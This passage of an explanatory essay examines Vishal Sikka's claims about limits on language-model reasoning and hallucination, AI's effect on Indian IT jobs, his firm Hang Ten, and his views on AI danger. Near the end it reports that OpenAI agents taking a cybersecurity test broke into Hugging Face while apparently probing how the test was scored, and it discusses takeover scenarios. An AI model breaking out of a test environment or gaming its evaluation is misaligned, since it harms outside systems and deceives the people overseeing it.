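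Even so, a problem's time complexity does not reliably predict how much a real model has to write. *LLM Complexity* (2026) reports two cases in which token use does not rise steadily with worst-case complexity.

The Sikkas cite as evidence a 2025 Apple study in which reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on harder versions of puzzles such as the Towers of Hanoi. In that puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Moving n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 10 disks need 1,023 and 20 need more than a million. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, contend that the experimental set-up confounded this result, and recast the collapse as an "agentic gap".

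The dispute continued a year later. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, thought the Apple team had found a real limit on how many steps a model's training lets it follow, and that newer models seemed to have raised it unevenly. In either case, the limit changes with training, so it cannot be the fixed limit in Theorem 1.

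### Other proofs about hallucination

Xu and colleagues' 2024 theorem on hallucination is more careful and broader than the Sikkas'. They count any departure from the correct output as a hallucination, and they represent the truth as a function that a computer could in principle calculate. They construct a function that disagrees with each model in turn, much as in the proof of the time-hierarchy theorem. For every language model, there is such a function on which it errs infinitely often, regardless of its design or training. They conclude that a model cannot eliminate its own hallucinations, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends this conclusion to a second model that corrects the first.

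A model can hallucinate on infinitely many questions and still rarely do so in practice. For example, a model that failed on every question longer than a million words would fail on infinitely many questions, but hardly anyone would notice. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as desired, given suitable algorithms, enough good training data and some knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. Their result is compatible with Xu and colleagues' inevitability theorem, since an infinite set of questions can have a tiny probability. A company cannot use the result to determine whether its own data are good enough. But the result does imply that when a model often gets ordinary questions wrong, the cause is its data or its algorithms rather than the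 inevitability that Xu and colleagues proved.

A model can also decline to answer. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects to calling every error a hallucination and points out that a model faced with an unsolvable problem can say that it cannot solve it. A model that has run out of steps on a long calculation can give the same reply. Theorem 1 does not account for this, so even if a model had too few steps, the theorem would not show that the model must hallucinate.

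*(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) finds that a detector that has seen only true statements generally cannot succeed, because a statement new to it may be false or may be a true one it hasn't seen yet. If the detector also sees labeled false statements, detection becomes possible in every case the framework covers. The detector is guaranteed to get it right eventually, but not within any set time. The paper puts no limit on the detector's computing power, so the obstacle it identifies is missing information rather than the missing computation in the Sikkas' argument. Experts who label errors can supply that information.

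### Mathematics as a test

Research mathematics is a demanding test of whether models can do complex work, because a proof may run to many pages and one bad step can invalidate it. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine, it did so in one shot. The magazine asked whether a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, had verified the result along the way. Bubeck replied that people don't use Lean when they reason.

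In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

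These results contradict the Sikkas' broad claim that models cannot do complex work. They do not refute the narrower claim about worst cases, since a model can prove many theorems and still fail on infinitely many others. The withdrawn papers illustrate the Sikkas' other concern. A wrong sign is easy to miss in a long manuscript, but Lean would reject a proof that depended on one if someone had stated the theorem correctly.

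Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of leading open models in which 30% to 60% of the written "thinking steps" had minimal effect on the answers to math questions. A model may thus be right for reasons other than the ones it writes down, and the Sikkas might call its answer a hallucination under their paper's wide definition. This matters little for a finished proof, because a reader or a program can check each line without knowing how the model found it. A sales forecast has no such lines to check, so the user has more reason to care how the model reached it.

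An outside checker also makes unreliable models more useful. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives the chance that a reliable checker will find a correct answer in k attempts as about 1 − e^(−pk), where p is the chance of success on each attempt. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 95% chance after 60 attempts. Without the checker, if the model's most common answer is used instead, more attempts eventually stop improving the result, because the model cannot distinguish correct answers from plausible wrong ones.

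Sikka and Sikka recommend composite systems, which join language models to other software, and they accept that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities" than one. This is hard to reconcile with their theorem, which covers agents as well as single models. A model that writes 1,000 tokens is already the same network run 1,000 times, and an agent that checks another agent's work is part of a composite system. But the recommendation is good and does not depend on the theorem. The proof checker Lean, for example, is useful because it works differently from the model that wrote the proof, so it is unlikely to repeat the model's mistakes.

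The theorem prover Lean can check a proof, but not whether the theorem is the one its user cares about. *Automation and Validation* (2025) argues that people are far more likely to prove the wrong thing than to have a theorem prover fail, and gives an example from work on Amazon's drone program. Some collision-avoidance software came with a formal guarantee, but the guarantee covered only objects flying at precisely constant velocity and at precisely the same altitude, and drones that flew so predictably would not have needed the software.

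## Sikka on jobs, replacement and the danger from AI

Sikka defines amplification by what AI does for the person using it. The definition leaves out that person's colleagues, who may have no work left once one employee can do the work of fifteen. He described such a case in February 2026. Four months later, he launched a company whose lead investor expects the business to grow faster than its headcount.

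### Fifteen engineers and one

At a summit on AI in India, Sikka talked about a friend from his student days at Stanford who runs a large public service. In the transcript published by Digital Watch, he says that 15 world-class engineers took nine months to build the service, and that the friend recently rebuilt it alone in 14 days with an AI coding tool. Sikka put the productivity gain at "more than 250 times", but added that his friend is a genius and that not everyone gets such a gain.

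The arithmetic is correct. Fifteen people over nine months work about 4,100 person-days, and 4,100 divided by 14 is about 293. If the engineers took weekends off and the friend did not, the figure falls to about 209.

The comparison still overstates the gain from the tool, because the friend was rebuilding a working service and could see what it should do, which the engineers had to work out. If that took half of the engineers' time, the gain on the rest is closer to 147 times, which is still very large.

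In a more extreme example from his own work, he said he had recreated in under an hour a system that a team of up to 500 engineers had needed two and a half years to build, according to Inshorts' *What took 500 engineers 2.5 'painful' years*. Taken literally, that is a gain of up to 2.5 million times. A figure that large suggests that he did not repeat much of the team's work, such as testing the system and fitting it to its customers.

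Sikka did not say at the summit that anyone had lost a job, although a Business Today video was headlined *One Person, 14 Days, 15 Engineers Replaced* (2026). The engineers had already finished the original service. The effect on employment comes with the next project, when the friend decides how many people to hire.

That effect depends on demand. If each engineer's output rises by a factor g and demand for software rises by a factor d, the number of engineers needed is multiplied by d/g. With demand fixed and g at 293, the friend needs one person for two weeks, and the other 14 have to find work elsewhere. To keep all 15 busy, customers would have to want 293 times as much software. Most teams will gain far less than a genius rebuilding his own service, so demand would not have to grow as much to keep everyone employed. If output per engineer doubles and demand grows by half, a team of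 15 shrinks to about 11. If demand triples instead, the team grows to 22 or 23.

The coding tool is the same in all these cases. Sikka's distinction between amplifying and replacing therefore works for the person using the tool, but an employer or a government cannot use it to predict what will happen to the rest of the team. He came close to saying this himself in Business Today's *AI disruption in software isn’t sudden, says former Infosys CEO Vishal Sikka* (2026), where he said that AI "empowers some people" far more than others.

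### The answer for India

In 2018, Sikka told Knowledge at Wharton that automation would have a huge effect on jobs in IT services and in services generally, and that India had one of the largest populations at risk in the near term. He considered the phrase "jobless growth" inaccurate because companies were still adding staff, although their revenue was growing much faster than their headcount.

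In the same interview, he said that a friend with 50,000 people in one part of his business thought he could do the work better with a quarter of them, which would remove 37,500 jobs. Sikka used this as an example of a clear return on investment in AI, but added that companies should think beyond such savings. He also complained that too much AI investment went into automating existing work.

His answer to the loss of jobs was to train huge numbers of people in new technology and teach them to find problems worth solving, until there were "a billion entrepreneurs". He used "entrepreneur" loosely, for anyone computer-literate enough to work with AI systems or build them. At the time he estimated that half a percent of the world's population, or roughly 38 million people, could program, so a billion was a very distant goal. It looks closer now that people can produce software by describing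 what they want, but a skill that a billion people have is also worth less to each of them in the job market.

The answer works only if new work appears about as fast as old work disappears, and if the people who lose the old work can do the new work. Sikka recognizes the first condition. In February 2026, with Indian IT shares down about 15% for the month, he told CNBC-TV18 that the "equation" was whether the industry could adapt faster than AI destroys its existing work. Business Today also quotes him as saying that "those who make that switch will survive" and that the collective potential of India's 1.7 million IT services workers is infinite. But a company can make the switch and survive with far fewer people, so its survival does not satisfy the second condition.

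In 2018, Sikka was astounded at how many people with engineering degrees were driving Uber and Ola cabs in Bangalore. His observation counts against education as a sufficient remedy, because those drivers already had the training but lacked jobs that used it.

### New work so far

The optimists include the current leaders of Infosys, Sikka's old company. Its chairman, Nandan Nilekani, told shareholders in June 2026 that AI would amplify IT firms rather than replace them. He forecast a $400 billion market for AI-first services by 2030 (Rediff, *Nandan Nilekani On How AI Will Amplify IT Firms*, 2026). *Infosys boss says vibe coding is no threat* (Sharwood, 2026) gives his reasons. Companies now urgently want to modernize software they have accumulated over decades, and Nilekani expects many to choose custom replacements over packaged programs. Someone must still test the new systems, secure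 them and connect them to the old ones.

Nilekani has an obvious interest in saying so. Sharwood notes that Nilekani did not mention "AI deflation", the fall in services revenue that Infosys and its Indian rivals had recently called likely because coding tools leave them less work. That admission deserves more weight than his forecast because it hurts the companies making it.

In October the Infosys chief executive, Salil Parekh, said that AI services brought in over 8% of revenue and could make up almost half of the company's work within two to three years. Rediff's *Infosys CEO Predicts AI Will Drive Half Of Company's Work* (2026) adds that Infosys was hiring graduates and training them in AI. If AI services rise from 8% to half of revenue, the older work will shrink unless total revenue grows by about 84%, though Infosys might also relabel some of the older work as AI. Even 84% growth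 would not guarantee jobs, because revenue can grow faster than headcount, as Sikka said in 2018.

Late in the year, two other founders of Infosys described how AI was changing engineers' work. N. R. Narayana Murthy said that AI was increasingly replacing routine coding, testing and documentation, according to IANS's *We need to turn AI from a job eliminator* (2026). In Free Press Journal's *AI Impact On IT Jobs*, S. Gopalakrishnan urged engineers to learn to review, debug and certify AI-written code. This is real new work that keeps human judgment in the process, as Sikka wants. But it suits experienced engineers best, and many of them learned to spot bad code by writing routine code.

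Early figures from the United States fit that worry. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records to study the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in those occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. The losses came mainly where AI tends to automate tasks rather than augment people, which lends some support to Sikka's distinction. An October 2025 study of the whole American labor market by the Yale Budget Lab and Brookings found no discernible disruption since the launch of ChatGPT. The two findings are compatible, because young workers in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce. Both studies predate the coding agents of 2026, and neither covers India.

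Sikka's answer depends on new work appearing and going to the people who lost the old work. There is decent evidence that new work is appearing, but much weaker evidence that those people are getting it.

### Hang Ten Systems

In June 2026 Sikka launched Hang Ten Systems, a services firm that builds, changes and runs software for large companies using AI agents. The venture capital firm Mayfield led its $32 million first funding round, and the venture arm of the oil company Saudi Aramco took part. Channel Dive lists Siemens Energy and the German healthcare company Fresenius among its customers.

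*Rebuilding Enterprise Software for the Agentic Era* (Chaddha, 2026) describes how companies have for decades bought standard software and then paid repeatedly to configure, customize and test it. Chaddha, who runs Mayfield, expects agents that write code to make custom software cheap enough to replace much of this. Sikka gave a similar account in a blog post quoted by Channel Dive. He promised software "at a fraction of the cost and time", produced by code-writing agents, a library of reusable skills and forward-deployed engineers, who work closely with the customer. Specialties include finance, human resources and moving companies to newer SAP systems.

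Large teams from firms like Infosys have traditionally done this work. Sikka and Nilekani agree that companies will want more custom software, but they differ on how many people will be needed to supply it. Mayfield said that Hang Ten's model would let it grow faster than its headcount. In 2018, Sikka described this pattern as the source of India's employment gap.

Hang Ten partly fits the amplification view. Its engineers can do far more than before, and customers get software they could not previously afford. Sikka says he wants to close the gap between the few companies that benefit greatly from AI and the many "stuck at the starting line". But judgment has moved from the customer to the vendor. With hila, Vianai wanted the finance manager or analyst to check the answer. Hang Ten's launch announcement lists "the judgment to deliver real value" among the things the firm itself brings, so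 the customer is buying judgment along with the software, as it would from a consultancy. Chaddha stresses continuous change at low cost but does not explain who approves a change before it goes live.

Vianai's current status is unclear. Sikka still appeared as its founder and chief executive in February 2026. By June, Channel Dive was saying he had "most recently" run an AI-based analytics firm, and Chaddha's account of his career goes from SAP to Infosys to Hang Ten without mentioning Vianai. Neither source reports that Vianai has closed, been sold or found a new chief executive. Sikka appears to run Hang Ten now and no longer run Vianai day to day.

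Vianai had cut jobs before. It bought the Israeli startup Dealtale in May 2022 for around $20 million and shut it the following year, telling all 70 employees that they would lose their jobs, according to CTech's *Vianai Systems*. Nothing suggests that AI replaced them.

### "An existential issue" and "nonsense"

Sikka's statements about danger seem to conflict. In his February 2026 speech he called AI safety "an existential issue". He said people could make swarms of agents do "completely reckless things" and that "we don't yet have ways to understand or deal with this". He wanted the rigor that people have applied to nuclear power for 80 years. The same week, in Business Today's *AI Is Just A Tool, Not A Friend* (2026), he strongly supported regulation. Yet he has also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, "nonsense",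 and in September he used the same word for the idea of AI ending humanity.

The September remark followed a series of warnings from the leading labs. *Will AI kill us all?* (Doyle, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then partly agreed that AI could "kill humans" (Hindustan Times, *‘Can’t be controlled by a handful’*, 2026). He also repeated his call for slower development, while the head of the chipmaker Nvidia urged the industry to "run as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026).

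According to the summary in Business Today's *'AI ending humanity is nonsense'* (2026), Sikka replied that people in "elite frontier labs" were making these statements and "who knows what the reasoning for that is". This casts doubt on their motives but doesn't answer their argument. Motives are a poor guide here, since a lab may gain from making its product sound powerful, but Coxon gave up his job, and Sikka sells services built on agents. In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) accept that the lab leaders may be acting in their own interest, but still warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

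The Associated Press's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) divides the doomsday scenarios into two kinds. In one, an AI that improves itself becomes superintelligent and takes control from people. In the other, people use AI to do the damage. This division removes most of the conflict between Sikka's statements. His warning about reckless swarms concerns misuse and unreliable software, while by "nonsense" he seems to mean the idea of machines that outthink and overpower everyone. The computer scientist Cal Newport holds a similar pair of views. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, he argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines and that simply scaling up language models will not be nearly enough.

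Some of the conflict remains. If people can direct swarms of agents that nobody knows how to stop, Sikka needs another argument for why the damage must stay well short of catastrophe, and his 2025 paper does not give one. Even if agents could not reliably complete complex tasks, they could do great harm by completing simple ones or by getting complex ones wrong.

Agents can also escape control without being superhuman. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the independent evaluator METR examined a July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The OpenAI agents that broke in were taking a cybersecurity test and seemed mainly to be trying to learn how it was scored. The incident was far less serious than human extinction, but it was not clearly a case of either misuse or superintelligence.

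Sikka's dismissal of AGI as "nonsense" is also hard to reconcile with his 2018 prediction that machines would do any precisely stated work far better than people within a generation or so. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which is close to what Sikka predicted. He may mean only that the term is vague, or that machines will never find problems for themselves, but neither point would make the systems he predicted safe.

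In 2018, Sikka told Knowledge at Wharton that "humanity will probably end" if people did not learn to innovate while machines took over repeatable work. He then cited the engineer Paul MacCready's view that a silicon life form would likely succeed an uncreative human race. Sikka was urging his audience to innovate rather than making a forecast, and the danger he had in mind was human passivity, but he did not dismiss the idea of extinction at the time.

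Sikka's comparison with nuclear power brings him closer to the people he dismissed. Nuclear regulators license a plant before it runs, send in independent inspectors and can shut it down, and they tightened their rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island. Similar rigor for AI would mean outside testing before release and delay when a system fails, which is much of what Amodei was asking for in September. This would be harder to achieve for AI than for nuclear power. Engineers understand the physics of a reactor, but Sikka says that nobody yet understands swarms of agents. Anyone who obtains a model's files can also copy them, which is impossible with uranium.
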